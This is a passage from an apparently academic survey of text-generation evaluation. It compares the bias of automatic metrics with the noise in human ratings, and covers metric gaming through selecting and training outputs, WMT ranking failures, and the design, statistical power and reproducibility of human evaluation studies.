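The second metric ranks the wrong system higher more often as the test set grows. With 100 items, noise sometimes pushes its average to the correct side of zero, but with 10,000 it almost never does. At that size, the 95% confidence interval typically runs from −0.07 to −0.03. Because the interval excludes zero, a paper would report that B is significantly better, although A is. The first metric ranks A higher, but its interval, from 0.03 to 0.07, also misses the true difference. Someone deciding whether A is worth a higher price would think the improvement is half as large as it is.

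Significance tests on metric scores account only for the sampling error $\varepsilon$, so a significant result means only that $\delta + b$, the true quality difference plus the metric's bias, is probably not zero. Separating $\delta$ from $b$ requires human ratings of at least some of the texts.

### When a biased metric beats noisy people

People are unbiased in the example, but with 100 ratings they still pick the wrong system about one time in six. A metric with a small bias and a very large test set picks the wrong system less often. Wei and Jia based the strongest statistical case for metrics on this trade-off, and they measured it on real data.

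They took 1,324 pairs of systems that translated into English at WMT between 2016 and 2019, and 136 pairs of summarisers from SummEval. They simulated repeated evaluations by bootstrapping, resampling the test items and ratings 10,000 times. For each pair, they compared the system that usually scored higher on the metric with the one people would rate higher given unlimited ratings. If the two differed, the metric was biased on that pair, and more text would not correct it. The table splits each scorer's errors into three parts, in percentage points.

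| Data and scorer | Pairs wrong | Noise in the human verdicts | Bias | Sampling of test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, BERTScore | 10.2% | 0.3 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| Translation, BLEU | 14.1% | 0.8 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| Translation, repeated human evaluation | 6.5% | 1.9 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Summaries, ROUGE | 29.6% | −0.6 | 29.4 | 0.8 |
| Summaries, BERTScore | 33.0% | −0.4 | 33.8 | −0.4 |

Bias causes nearly all of the metrics' errors, while human evaluators' errors come entirely from noise. Contributions to error can be negative because a metric that usually picks the wrong system sometimes picks the right one by chance. Even with unlimited test texts, BERTScore would pick the wrong translation system in 8.6% of pairs and the wrong summariser in a third of pairs.

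For translation, this makes BERTScore as accurate as a human evaluation with 600 ratings per system. WMT collected between 1,312 and 5,612 ratings per system in those years, so its full evaluations were more accurate than the metric. A team that can collect only 100 ratings per system would, on average, get more accurate results from BERTScore.

A simple model explains why a metric can be worth a fixed number of ratings. Suppose that the bias varies from one pair of systems to the next along a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation $\tau$. With endless test items, the metric orders two systems correctly with probability $\Phi(\delta/\tau)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. People who rate $n$ items do so with probability $\Phi(\delta\sqrt{n}/\sigma)$. The two are equal when

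$$n = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\tau}\right)^2,$$

whatever the size of $\delta$. With $\sigma = 1$, a typical bias of 0.05 makes the metric worth 400 rated items, and a typical bias of 0.15 makes it worth about 44.

The model can also be used in reverse to get a rough estimate of BERTScore's bias. Wei and Jia also calculated how well an ideal rater would do, one who gives every translation exactly its true score. Even this rater's average depends on the choice of test items, because translation quality varies, with a standard deviation of about 19 points out of 100. BERTScore was as accurate as 300 ratings per system from such a rater, which corresponds to a typical bias of about 1.6 points. With that bias, the metric would correctly order two systems five points apart almost every time, and two systems one point apart about 73% of the time. At WMT 2019, the best five Chinese-to-English systems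 were within three points of each other.

People also struggle to detect such gaps. According to Wei and Jia, reliably detecting a one-point difference would take at least 10,000 ratings from an ideal rater. They conclude that metrics may be the only evidence when researchers compare very similar systems, for example after removing one component to measure its contribution. They also report that BERTScore found a significant difference in over half of the pairs of systems for which people did not.

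That last point is weaker than it sounds. A metric's verdict can be stable and still wrong, and bias can most easily reverse a gap that is too small for people to detect. When two systems are one point apart, 73% accuracy is better than guessing, and better than 100 human ratings would achieve, but it is too low to publish the verdict as a finding.

The analysis also assumes that human ratings have no bias. The ratings came from crowd workers and researchers, and professional linguists sometimes rank the same systems differently. If crowd workers share a preference that linguists lack, collecting more crowd ratings will not remove the resulting bias, just as running a metric on more texts does not remove the metric's bias.

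Metrics have improved since 2021. *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites results from this year's WMT evaluation task, in which the best entry reached a system-level soft pairwise accuracy of 0.924 over eight translation directions. But chrF reached 0.890, up from 0.789 on the 2025 data. Since chrF has not changed, this year's systems were probably easier to tell apart, which may explain much of the apparent progress.

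### Biases that favour one kind of system

In the model above, the bias is also equally likely to favour either system. But several studies have found biases that help or hurt a whole class of systems.

The mismatch between BARTScore and human rankings of extractive summarisers, mentioned earlier, is one example. Yuan and colleagues found it by comparing the ranks that human scores and BARTScore gave to 24 summarisers from REALSumm, ten of them extractive. They expected the problem to fade as extractive systems went out of use, which is reasonable but doesn't help anyone comparing a new summariser with an extractive baseline. Part of the mismatch may be noise, since the human ranking is based on only 100 articles.

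Another bias concerns text written by people. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Bidimensional Leaderboards*, measured how much more a metric gives to machine text than to human text of the same rated quality. They fitted the model

$$s = \beta_0 \cdot \text{machine} + \beta_1 h + \gamma + \text{error},$$

where $s$ is the metric's score for a text, $h$ is the experts' rating, "machine" is 1 for a system's output and 0 for a person's, and $\gamma$ allows for some test items being harder than others. Because the regression holds the rating constant, $\beta_0$ is the extra score that a text gets merely for coming from a machine. They rescaled every metric to a standard deviation of 1, so that the sizes are comparable.

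| Task | Reference-based metric | $\beta_0$ | Reference-free metric | $\beta_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | BLEU | 0.62 | COMET-QE | 0.13 |
| Chinese to English | COMET | 0.27 | | |
| English to German | BLEU | 0.33 | COMET-QE | −0.17 |
| News summaries | ROUGE-L | 0.33 | COMET-QE | 0.02 |
| News summaries | BERTScore | −0.04 | | |
| Image captions | CIDEr | 0.43 | CLIP-S | −0.04 |

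These biases are large. BLEU's bias of 0.62 is four times the one that reversed the result in the worked example, on a roughly similar scale. Kasai and colleagues suggest that people vary their phrasing more than machines do, so a good human text often differs from the reference and loses points. BERTScore shows no bias on summaries, but the "human" summaries in that comparison were highlights joined together by a program and contained a lot of junk.

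The bias also matters when comparing two machines, because a system that learns to write more like a person would lose points for it. A metric can have this bias even if machines now write better than people. In the 2025 round of WMT, Kocmi and colleagues found that the human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs, so a metric that ranks machine translations above human ones may be right about the order and still exaggerate the gap.

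Leaving out the reference can introduce a new problem, even if it seems to solve the one in this table. A metric that scores a text from the source alone has the same input as the systems it scores. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that such a metric is itself a text generator, because one can search for the output it scores highest. The metric's "perfect" system is therefore known in advance, and other systems score higher by resembling it.

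They ran this search for three metrics. Prism-src, the reference-free version of PRISM, scores translations using a translation model's probabilities, so they searched by letting that model translate. For COMET-QE, they had a translation system produce many candidates and kept the one with the highest score. For QuestEval, a question-based metric for summaries, they built a summary by repeatedly adding the article sentence that raised the score most.

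Each of the three searches beat every real system on the metric it targeted, often by a wide margin. On German to English, the COMET-QE score rose from 0.347 for the best WMT entry to 0.478. By reference-based metrics, the texts that the searches produced were often no better than average. One German sentence says that a man isn't ill, he just has a bad hangover, and the German word for hangover also means "tomcat". Prism-src scored a translation in which the man has "only one powerful cat" higher (−0.4) than the correct one (−1.6).

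Deutsch and colleagues then used these optimised outputs as references instead of human-written ones. Systems' BERTScores against these references correlated at 0.95 on average with their Prism-src scores, and at 0.92 with their COMET-QE scores. Scoring a system without a reference is therefore roughly the same as measuring how close its output is to the text the metric scores highest, and a system loses points for writing something better.

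Prism-src and QuestEval also scored human-written texts below most systems' outputs. COMET-QE did so less often, probably because it was trained on human ratings, including ratings of human translations. This fits its small coefficients in Kasai and colleagues' table.

It is less clear how much this harms real rankings. Deutsch and colleagues had no human ratings of the optimised outputs, so they judged quality with other metrics. They also discuss an earlier study of Prism-src, which found no sign that the metric ranked systems too high for producing output like its own. They argue that the preference exists but did not visibly distort the rankings in that data. The distortion should be worst for a system built on the same model as the metric, or a better one.

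### Averaging several metrics

Averaging several metrics helps if their biases are unrelated, but it leaves any bias they share, however many metrics are averaged. Biases of 0.20, −0.15 and −0.05 cancel completely, whereas biases of −0.05, −0.15 and −0.25 average −0.15. In the worked example, the combination with the second set of biases scores the wrong system higher, although one of the three metrics ranks the systems correctly.

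In *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022) measured how much metrics have in common. They collected 270,000 scores from nine datasets covering dialogue, image descriptions, summaries and translation. For each text, they computed how often two scorers, either metrics or human ratings, ranked a pair of system outputs in opposite orders. Two metrics disagreed on 20% of pairs on average, and a metric and a human rating disagreed on 35%. Human ratings of different qualities, such as readability and content, disagreed on only 16%.

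They also trained a model to predict human ratings from all the metrics at once. On new data, Kendall's $\tau$ between its predictions and the human ratings rarely exceeded 0.4. Predicting one human rating from the other human ratings worked much better, and adding the metrics to those ratings barely helped.

Two features of the data exaggerate the contrast. For translation, the study compared only versions of three similar metrics, which were bound to agree. The human ratings of different qualities may also resemble each other because a rater who likes a text tends to rate it higher on every quality. The study also predates language-model judges, which work differently from the metrics it compared.

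Combining metrics sometimes helps. Kasai and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of three metrics to expert ratings, and for Chinese-to-English translation its correlation with the ratings was 0.61, against 0.55 for the best single metric. The gain depended on COMET-QE, the only one of the three that doesn't use a reference. On news summaries, the weighted sum did worse than the best single metric (0.29 against 0.41) because one unusual system distorted the fit. Both weighted sums relied on human ratings, unlike a simple average of metrics.

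A plain average of metrics can fail badly, as it did in the 2025 round of WMT. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* combined three trained metrics and two language-model judges with equal weights, partly so that their flaws would offset each other. These are its scores for two English-to-Egyptian Arabic systems, with the later human ratings.

| Scorer | Shy-hunyuan-MT | GPT-4.1 |
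|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.534 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.265 |
| MetricX-24 (0 is best) | −5.7 | −7.8 |
| GEMBA with Command A | 76.3 | 78.4 |
| GEMBA with GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | 84.1 |
| Combined rank (1 is best) | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| Human raters, out of 100 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

All three trained metrics preferred the system that people found almost worthless. One reason is probably its tendency to write standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, which metrics without a label for the target language are likely to miss. Both judges preferred GPT-4.1, as people did, but the trained metrics outweighed them. One of the judges was GPT-4.1, so it was judging its own output. No other language pair was this extreme.

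### Choosing outputs with the metric

A metric can also become biased after its release, when developers start using it to build systems. In a common method called minimum Bayes risk decoding, the system drafts perhaps 20 translations of a sentence. A metric compares each draft with the others, and the system outputs the one with the highest average score.

The method favours both good drafts and drafts that the metric overrates. Suppose that the quality of the drafts and the metric's error on them are independent and each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 20 drafts will on average score 2.64 above the mean, of which 1.32 is better quality and 1.32 is error, so the gain in score is twice the real gain. With 50 drafts the exaggeration grows to 1.59. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) also reports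 that larger pools of drafts make the problem worse, and that it occurs with every variant of the method tested and in summarisation too.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They had the translation model Tower-v2 translate English into Chinese, either by always taking the most probable next word or by using a metric to choose among 20 drafts.

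| How the model chose its output | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next word | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| Best of 20 by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| Best of 20 by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

Each metric gives the best score to the outputs selected with it. COMET's lead of 1.16 would normally mean a better than 90% chance that people prefer the new outputs, but that relationship doesn't hold when the metric was used to select the outputs. People tend to prefer translations selected this way, so the method is worth using, but the metric used to select them can't measure the gain.

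The same thing happens with language-model judges. When Prometheus 2, an open judge, chose the drafts for Chinese-to-English translation, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

Choosing training data with a metric had a milder effect. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 of 10 million examples, picked at random or by one of three metrics. Most metrics scored the models trained on the three metric-picked selections above the one trained on the random selection, so that improvement is probably real. But each of the three metrics gave the highest score to the model trained on its own selection, so the scores don't show which of the three selections was best.

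Researchers usually guard against this bias by selecting outputs with one metric and reporting another. For single translations, Pombal and colleagues found that selecting with BLEURT inflated COMET scores almost as much as selecting with COMET did, because the two metrics learned from similar data. At WMT 2024, a version of Tower-v2 that used COMET to choose its outputs came first by automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs they studied, but human evaluators disagreed with that ranking. Switching to xCOMET or MetricX would not have made comparisons involving this system more accurate. Their soft pairwise accuracy was 0.820 and 0.822, and COMET's was 0.828.

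One method tries to correct the inflated scores without human ratings. It learns, from systems that did not use COMET, which COMET score normally goes with a given set of other metrics' scores, then replaces the suspicious score with the predicted one. Against the strongest rival systems, this raised accuracy from 0.678 to 0.685. A version that used only reference-based metrics reached 0.866 over all rivals, but it was the best of many versions tried on the same test data.

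Training a system on a metric's scores can also bias the metric in that system's favour. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this is why Shy-hunyuan-MT did so well in the automatic ranking. Its developers had rewarded it during training for high scores from xCOMET and from GEMBA with the model DeepSeek V3, and the ranking used other versions of both metrics. The organisers had included GEMBA partly to counteract systems that choose their outputs with trained metrics, but then learned that some participants had trained on it.

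Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system. Human evaluators ranked it second for Chinese and Czech and in the top group for Italian. For Japanese, they scored it 79.9, lower than Mistral Medium's 84.8, although the automatic ranking had put Shy-hunyuan-MT first and Mistral Medium well below it.

Some developers have become more careful. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used one metric only to choose outputs and five others to evaluate them, and added human ratings for English to Japanese. The human ratings are more convincing because most of the five metrics are trained, like the one used to choose outputs. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes another way of choosing among drafts, which agrees much better with human judgment than the standard metric-based methods.

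Metrics can also affect a human evaluation when organisers use them to choose which systems people rate. In 2025, 36 teams entered the WMT translation task, but the organisers could afford human ratings for only about 18 systems per language pair, which they chose by automatic rank. For the others, the automatic rank became the official result. If the metrics underrated one of those systems, there were no human ratings to correct the error. For 2026, WMT planned to have people rate every submitted system, except perhaps obviously bad ones.

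## How human evaluation is run and how far it can be trusted

Human ratings exposed the errors in the automatic rankings above, but their quality depends on the study that produces them. Many papers describe that study too briefly for a reader to judge it. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 on generating longer texts for 20 details that anyone repeating a human evaluation would want to know. The median paper gave seven. Nearly all (98%) named the qualities that people rated, but only about half included the raters' instructions and 9% reported any statistical measure. None calculated in advance how many ratings it needed. These figures are generous, because a detail counted as reported if the paper gave any information about it.

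### The steps of a study

A team that wants to know which of two summarisers is better first has to choose a criterion and put it into words. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, defined coherence for their raters as "How well do the sentences in the story fragment fit together?" Even a plain word like "grammar" can need more explanation than that. Two English teachers in their study disagreed about the grammar of a story full of slang. One marked it down for breaking the rules, and the other thought the slang suited the story.

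A 2020 survey by Howcroft and colleagues, cited in *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues, 2026), found substantial inconsistencies in how researchers define evaluation criteria. If two papers both report "fluency", their raters may have answered different questions.

Next the team recruits raters and decides what each of them will see. Raters shouldn't know which system wrote a text, and the order should be random, since people may grow stricter or more tired as they go. Each rater should also score both systems on the same items, because raters can differ more than systems do. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), six professional translators marked errors in Chinese-to-English translations. The strictest deducted an average of 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient 3.50,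 while the averages for all eight machine translation systems fell between 5.03 and 5.85. If the strictest translator had rated only system A and the most lenient only system B, the difference in scores would mostly have reflected how strict the translators were. Freitag and colleagues avoided this by giving each translator all ten versions of every document they rated, unlabelled and in random order.

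Several people usually rate each item, three being the most common number, and the team then checks how well they agree. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading, because people who give nearly every text the same score will often agree by luck. Cohen's $\kappa$ corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. If two raters each accept 90% of the texts, they agree on 82% by chance ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Agreeing on 85% then gives a $\kappa$ of only 0.17.

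A low value can therefore mean careless raters, a vague criterion or texts that are all much the same. The story study is an example of the last case, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic for any number of raters. Three teachers agreed exactly on the grammar score for 24.5% of the machine-written stories, against 17.5% for three crowd workers. Yet alpha was 0.00 for the teachers and 0.11 for the crowd workers, because the teachers gave almost every story a high score.

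Finally, the team tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. It subtracts B's rating from A's on each item and divides the average difference by its standard error. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of items. Suppose A leads by 0.15 points over 200 articles and the differences have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 0.071 and the ratio is 2.1, just above the 1.96 required by a two-sided test at the 5% level. A team that tests four unrelated qualities this way has a 19% chance of at least one "significant" result even if the systems are equally good, so it should name its main criterion beforehand.

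### Criteria that come from readers

Researchers normally choose the criteria themselves. Pham and colleagues wanted to find out what German readers notice in a machine-written text, so they started with about 40 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "simple" and "complicated", and cut them to about 20 per task after a small trial. Readers rated 45 translations and 40 summaries on a scale from 0 to 6 between the two adjectives in each pair. In all, 350 participants rated translations and 425 rated summaries, and nobody told them that machines had written the texts.

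Crowd studies need to filter out careless answers. The researchers excluded anyone who finished the ten-minute survey within four minutes or rated every adjective pair the same, and they repeated two pairs to catch inconsistent answers. That left 10 to 20 ratings per text. Factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, reduced the adjectives to four qualities per task: precision, complexity, grammaticality and transparency for translations, and linguistic logic, complexity, clarity and predictability for summaries.

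Of the four, the first accounted for over half of the variation in the ratings for both tasks, while predictability accounted for 2.6%. Readers seem to form mostly one impression of a text, with some finer distinctions. Studies that ask for five separate scores may therefore be wrong to treat them as five independent findings.

In a second round, Pham and colleagues asked new groups about only one adjective pair per quality. The new ratings correlated with the old ones at about 0.8, which is good, although the researchers had picked texts from a wide range of quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. They later collected ratings of texts from GPT-4o and several small open models in the same way. The method carries over to language models without change, but these ratings can't be used to judge how good the models are, because the researchers again deliberately chose both good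 and bad outputs.

Readers in these studies had to judge the language and ignore the content as far as they could. One summary describes the poet Viktor von Strauss und Torney as the first ambassador of the People's Republic of China, which was founded half a century after his death. It still got 3.5 out of 6 for linguistic logic, above the middle of the scale. Such studies do measure readers' experience, but a publisher who cares about facts would need to ask a different question and use raters who can look things up.

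### Ways of asking

| Protocol | What the rater does | Cost | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale, such as 1 to 5 | scores one quality of a text | low | the level of each system |
| Direct assessment | scores a text from 0 to 100 | low | the same, in finer steps |
| Pairwise preference | picks the better of two texts | low for two systems, but ten systems make 45 pairs | which text people prefer, but not whether both are bad |
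| Error marking, such as MQM | marks each error and grades it | high, needs trained raters | what goes wrong, and how badly |
| Task-based test | uses the text to do something | usually the highest | whether the text helps anyone |

Of the papers Mei and colleagues read, 26% used yes-or-no judgments. Pairwise comparisons, labelled scales and numeric scales each appeared in a little over a fifth.

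Rating scales are cheap, but a 4 may mean "good" to one rater and "mediocre" to another, and a score of 70 out of 100 doesn't show what was wrong with the text. Asking raters which of two texts is better avoids the first problem, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same text. But it doesn't show how much better that text is. If 60% of raters prefer generator A, it may be slightly better in a way most people notice, or much better but only in some texts.

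MQM takes more work. Freitag and colleagues had translators highlight every error, up to five per segment, and label its type and severity. They gave minor errors the usual 1 point and major errors the usual 5, but gave minor punctuation errors 0.1 and a segment too garbled to analyse 25. They tried major weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with a clear separation of systems. Someone with other priorities can reweight the same errors later without new ratings, which is impossible with a rating scale. The labels also show which errors lie behind a system's score. Of the English-to-German systems, Tohoku's made the fewest accuracy errors and eTranslation's the fewest fluency errors, so a customer can choose between them according to which kind of error matters more.

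MQM and plain scores from professionals can rank systems almost identically, and the plain scores are cheaper and quicker to collect. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021), which compares ways for a translation system to choose its output, used MQM with nine translators for its main results and professionals' scores for side experiments, and found that the two rankings nearly matched. Freitag and colleagues still argue that close systems need MQM, citing two Chinese-to-English systems that differed by only 0.04 on the professionals' 0-to-6 scale but by far more in MQM points. However, MQM has a longer scale, and as a share of the distance between the best and worst machine systems, the gap was similar, at 29% for the professionals' scores and 35% for MQM. Rater agreement is a better argument for MQM. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in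 Large Language Models* (2023) reports that pairs of MQM raters agreed at 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, significantly better than raters who used scales.

Task-based tests come closest to measuring what a buyer wants to know. A team might give nurses two versions of a shift report and count how many treatment decisions they get right with each. Such tests are rare because each task needs its own design and the text is only one of many things that affect how people do. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2015 count in which about 75% of published systems were evaluated by judging the text by itself, and estimate from their own sample of recent papers that the share has reached 90% or more. They also cite a 2008 experiment in which a system's resemblance to human writing could be completely unrelated to how well people performed with its output.

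### Who does the rating

Freitag and colleagues ran the largest comparison of raters, using the best systems from WMT 2020. For Chinese to English, WMT had used crowd workers, who compared each translation with a reference and scored it from 0 to 100. Freitag and colleagues added three evaluations in which raters saw the source and the whole document: crowd workers on a scale from 0 to 6, professional translators on the same scale, and other professionals with MQM. The table shows six of the ten entries.

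| Translation | WMT rank (of 9) | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not scored | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Human B | 9 | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |
| DiDi_NLP | 2 | 4.91 | 3.95 | 5.48 |
| Online-B | 5 | 4.83 | 3.89 | 5.85 |

WMT's crowd ranked a professional human translation last, while the professionals who used MQM ranked it second. This one entry accounts for a large part of the disagreement between the two rankings, which were negatively correlated. Among the eight machine systems, the two evaluations ordered 18 of 28 pairs the same way, which is poor agreement but better than the 14 expected by chance.

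WMT's method differed from MQM in several respects, so the raters may not account for all of the disagreement. The two middle columns are a cleaner test because they use the same scale. The crowd gave a machine system the highest score and hardly separated human translations from machine ones, while the professionals scored both human translations well above every system. English to German also had a third human version, made by linguists who reworded an existing translation as much as possible. WMT's raters ranked it last of ten, while the professionals ranked it third, behind the other two human versions. Less expert raters apparently prefer literal translations, which are easy to check against the original. A system that learned to translate more freely would lose points with them for the same reason that it loses points with BLEU.

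Crowd workers have similar trouble with stories. Karpinska and colleagues collected two stories for each of 200 prompts, one by a person and one by GPT-2, a 2019 language model that wrote grammatical but rambling text. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and three English teachers rated the stories from 1 to 5. Separate groups of workers rated the human stories on three different days.

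| Raters | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one story at a time | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd, both stories side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

If the researchers had run the study on only one of the three days, they might have concluded that GPT-2 stuck to the prompt as well as people did. Seeing the stories side by side helped the crowd workers a great deal, probably because workers who see only incoherent stories start to grade them leniently. The teachers didn't need the side-by-side comparison, but they said it took them 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, and most crowd workers rated only one or two.

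Many crowd workers can't have read the texts properly, even though all of them had passed the usual filters for experience and approval. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median time per story was under 40 seconds, and one worker's median was 13 seconds. The teachers spent longer on the machine's stories than on the human ones (87 seconds against 70) because they were trying to work out what the author meant, while crowd workers spent less time on them. Experts cost less than one might expect. Three ratings for each of 200 stories cost $144 from crowd workers, $187.50 from teachers the researchers knew and $262.50 from teachers on a freelance site.

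Gehrmann and colleagues report that crowd workers can judge many qualities of a summary if researchers interpret the results carefully, but not whether the summary repeats itself or is useful.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 untrained people to judge whether a person or a machine had written a story, news article or recipe. They were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was the much larger GPT-3. Their explanations mentioned form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as content. They also interpreted the same features differently. For example, some took formal language as evidence of a human author, while others took it as evidence of a machine. The researchers then tried three kinds of short training on new groups. Practice with worked examples helped most, but accuracy still reached only about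 55%.

A result of 50% means that untrained readers who look at spelling can't tell GPT-3's text from human text. They may miss a model's false statements or contradictions, so the result doesn't show that GPT-3 wrote as well as people. GPT-3 is six years old and today's models write far better, so asking whether a text looks human is probably even less useful now.

Stronger systems also mean that researchers can no longer check raters by seeing whether they prefer human texts. Freitag and colleagues and Karpinska and colleagues both took this preference as a good sign in their experts, which was reasonable for the systems of 2019 and 2020. By the 2025 round of WMT, however, human translations often fell outside the top group. Raters who now prefer the machine's text may be careless or may be right, so researchers need another test, such as mixing in texts whose quality they already know.

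### How many items and how many raters

Good raters can still miss a real difference if they rate too few texts. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

Let $d$ be the standardised difference, meaning the true average difference between two systems on the same item divided by the standard deviation of those differences. With $n$ items, the ratio that the test computes varies around $d\sqrt{n}$ with a standard deviation of 1. It has to exceed 1.96. For this to happen 80% of the time its centre must lie another 0.84 higher, since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So $d\sqrt{n} = 2.80$, and

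$$n = \frac{2.80^2}{d^2} = \frac{7.84}{d^2}.$$

The median study in Mei and colleagues' sample, among those that gave a number, used 170 items. The last column shows its power.

| Standardised difference | Items needed for 80% power | Power with 170 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | over 99% |
| 0.2 | 196 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 784 | 26% |
| 0.05 | 3,136 | 10% |

If the differences on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, then 0.1 in the first column is a tenth of a point. Two strong systems may well be that close, and a typical study would miss the difference three times out of four.

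Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference and found that 69% used 100 items or fewer. They estimated the power of such studies by simulation, because ratings vary between items and between raters in ways that the simple formula ignores. The method is easy to copy:

1. Assume a true difference between the systems and realistic variation, for example from an earlier study.
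2. Generate artificial ratings for the planned number of items and raters.
3. Run the planned significance test on them.
4. Repeat thousands of times and count how often the test finds a significant difference in the right direction.

With variation typical of the data examined, three raters scoring 100 items gave too little statistical power to detect a difference between systems unless it was at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even when ratings varied little, detecting a difference of a twentieth of the scale took ten or more raters for each of 100 items.

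Small studies also exaggerate the differences they detect. With a true $d$ of 0.1 and 100 items, only 17% of studies reach significance, and those overstate the difference by a factor of about 2.5 on average, because only an overestimate is large enough to be significant. If journals and conferences favour significant results, readers see mostly the overestimates.

Adding items doesn't help with every kind of variation. If each of $m$ raters scores both systems on all $n$ items, the variance of the estimated difference is

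$$\frac{\sigma_I^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{nm},$$

where $\sigma_I$ measures how much the difference between the systems varies from item to item, $\sigma_R$ how much raters vary in their general preference for one system, and $\sigma_E$ what is left over. Only more raters reduce the middle term. Suppose that $\sigma_R$ is 0.3 points. Three raters then leave a standard error of 0.17 even if they read a million texts, and detecting a true difference of 0.1 points would take about 71 raters. A study with three raters can show what those three people prefer, but its verdict may change with the next three.

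For translation, Freitag and colleagues estimated how many MQM ratings per system are needed for a ranking that agrees with their full data at a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.9. They estimated 951 for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English, where the differences between systems were smaller relative to the number of errors. They also found that a fixed number of ratings gives a more reliable ranking if raters score three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than if they score long stretches of a few. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for recording the details of a study, includes a question about the statistical power of the sample. Judging by the papers that Mei and colleagues read, few researchers calculate it.

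### Repeating the studies

The ReproHum project tested human evaluations by having other laboratories repeat them. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) presents the latest results, which cover six experiments. The last column of the table gives the share of system pairs ranked in the same order as in the original study.

| What people rated | Raters in the repeat | Pairs in the same order |
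|---|---|---|
| Readability of questions about children's stories | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Informativeness of summaries in another language | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning | 120 in each of two repeats | 6 of 6, both times |
| Whether a text in a new style keeps the meaning | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Whether scientific definitions are true | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Overall quality of extracted summaries | 4 in each of two repeats | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |

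Only half of the experiments held up perfectly when repeated. In the style experiment, the system that had scored highest, with 90 out of 100, came last in the repeat with 46. In the experiment on scientific definitions, the original raters found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions, and the new raters found them in 57%, 51% and 54%, so a clear ranking became a near tie.

Scores can also change a lot when an evaluation is repeated, even if the ranking stays the same. The three sets of questions about children's stories scored 4.95, 4.71 and 4.08 out of 5 the first time, and 4.38, 3.85 and 3.14 the second. This doesn't matter for deciding which system is better, but it matters a great deal when comparing scores from different papers.

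Belz and colleagues measure such shifts with a coefficient of variation, which is roughly the standard deviation of the repeated scores as a percentage of their average. They call a value up to about 10 good and one above about 30 poor. Of the 26 experiments that the project's laboratories repeated for the 2023 to 2025 rounds, 8 were good, 13 medium and 5 poor. Experiments with more raters and with only two or three possible answers tended to repeat better, and so did those that asked people to compare texts (16 on average, against 23 for scoring texts one by one). Experiments that asked people to count things in a text repeated worst, and one of them had a coefficient of 85 despite having over 130 raters in each run. There were few experiments, and several of these features occurred together, so it isn't clear which of them affects repeatability. The organisers expect the 2025 round to be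 the last.

The sample is probably also favourable, because the original researchers had agreed to take part and supplied detailed information about their experiments. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 5% of human evaluations could be repeated using only public information.

### Are people too noisy to be the standard?

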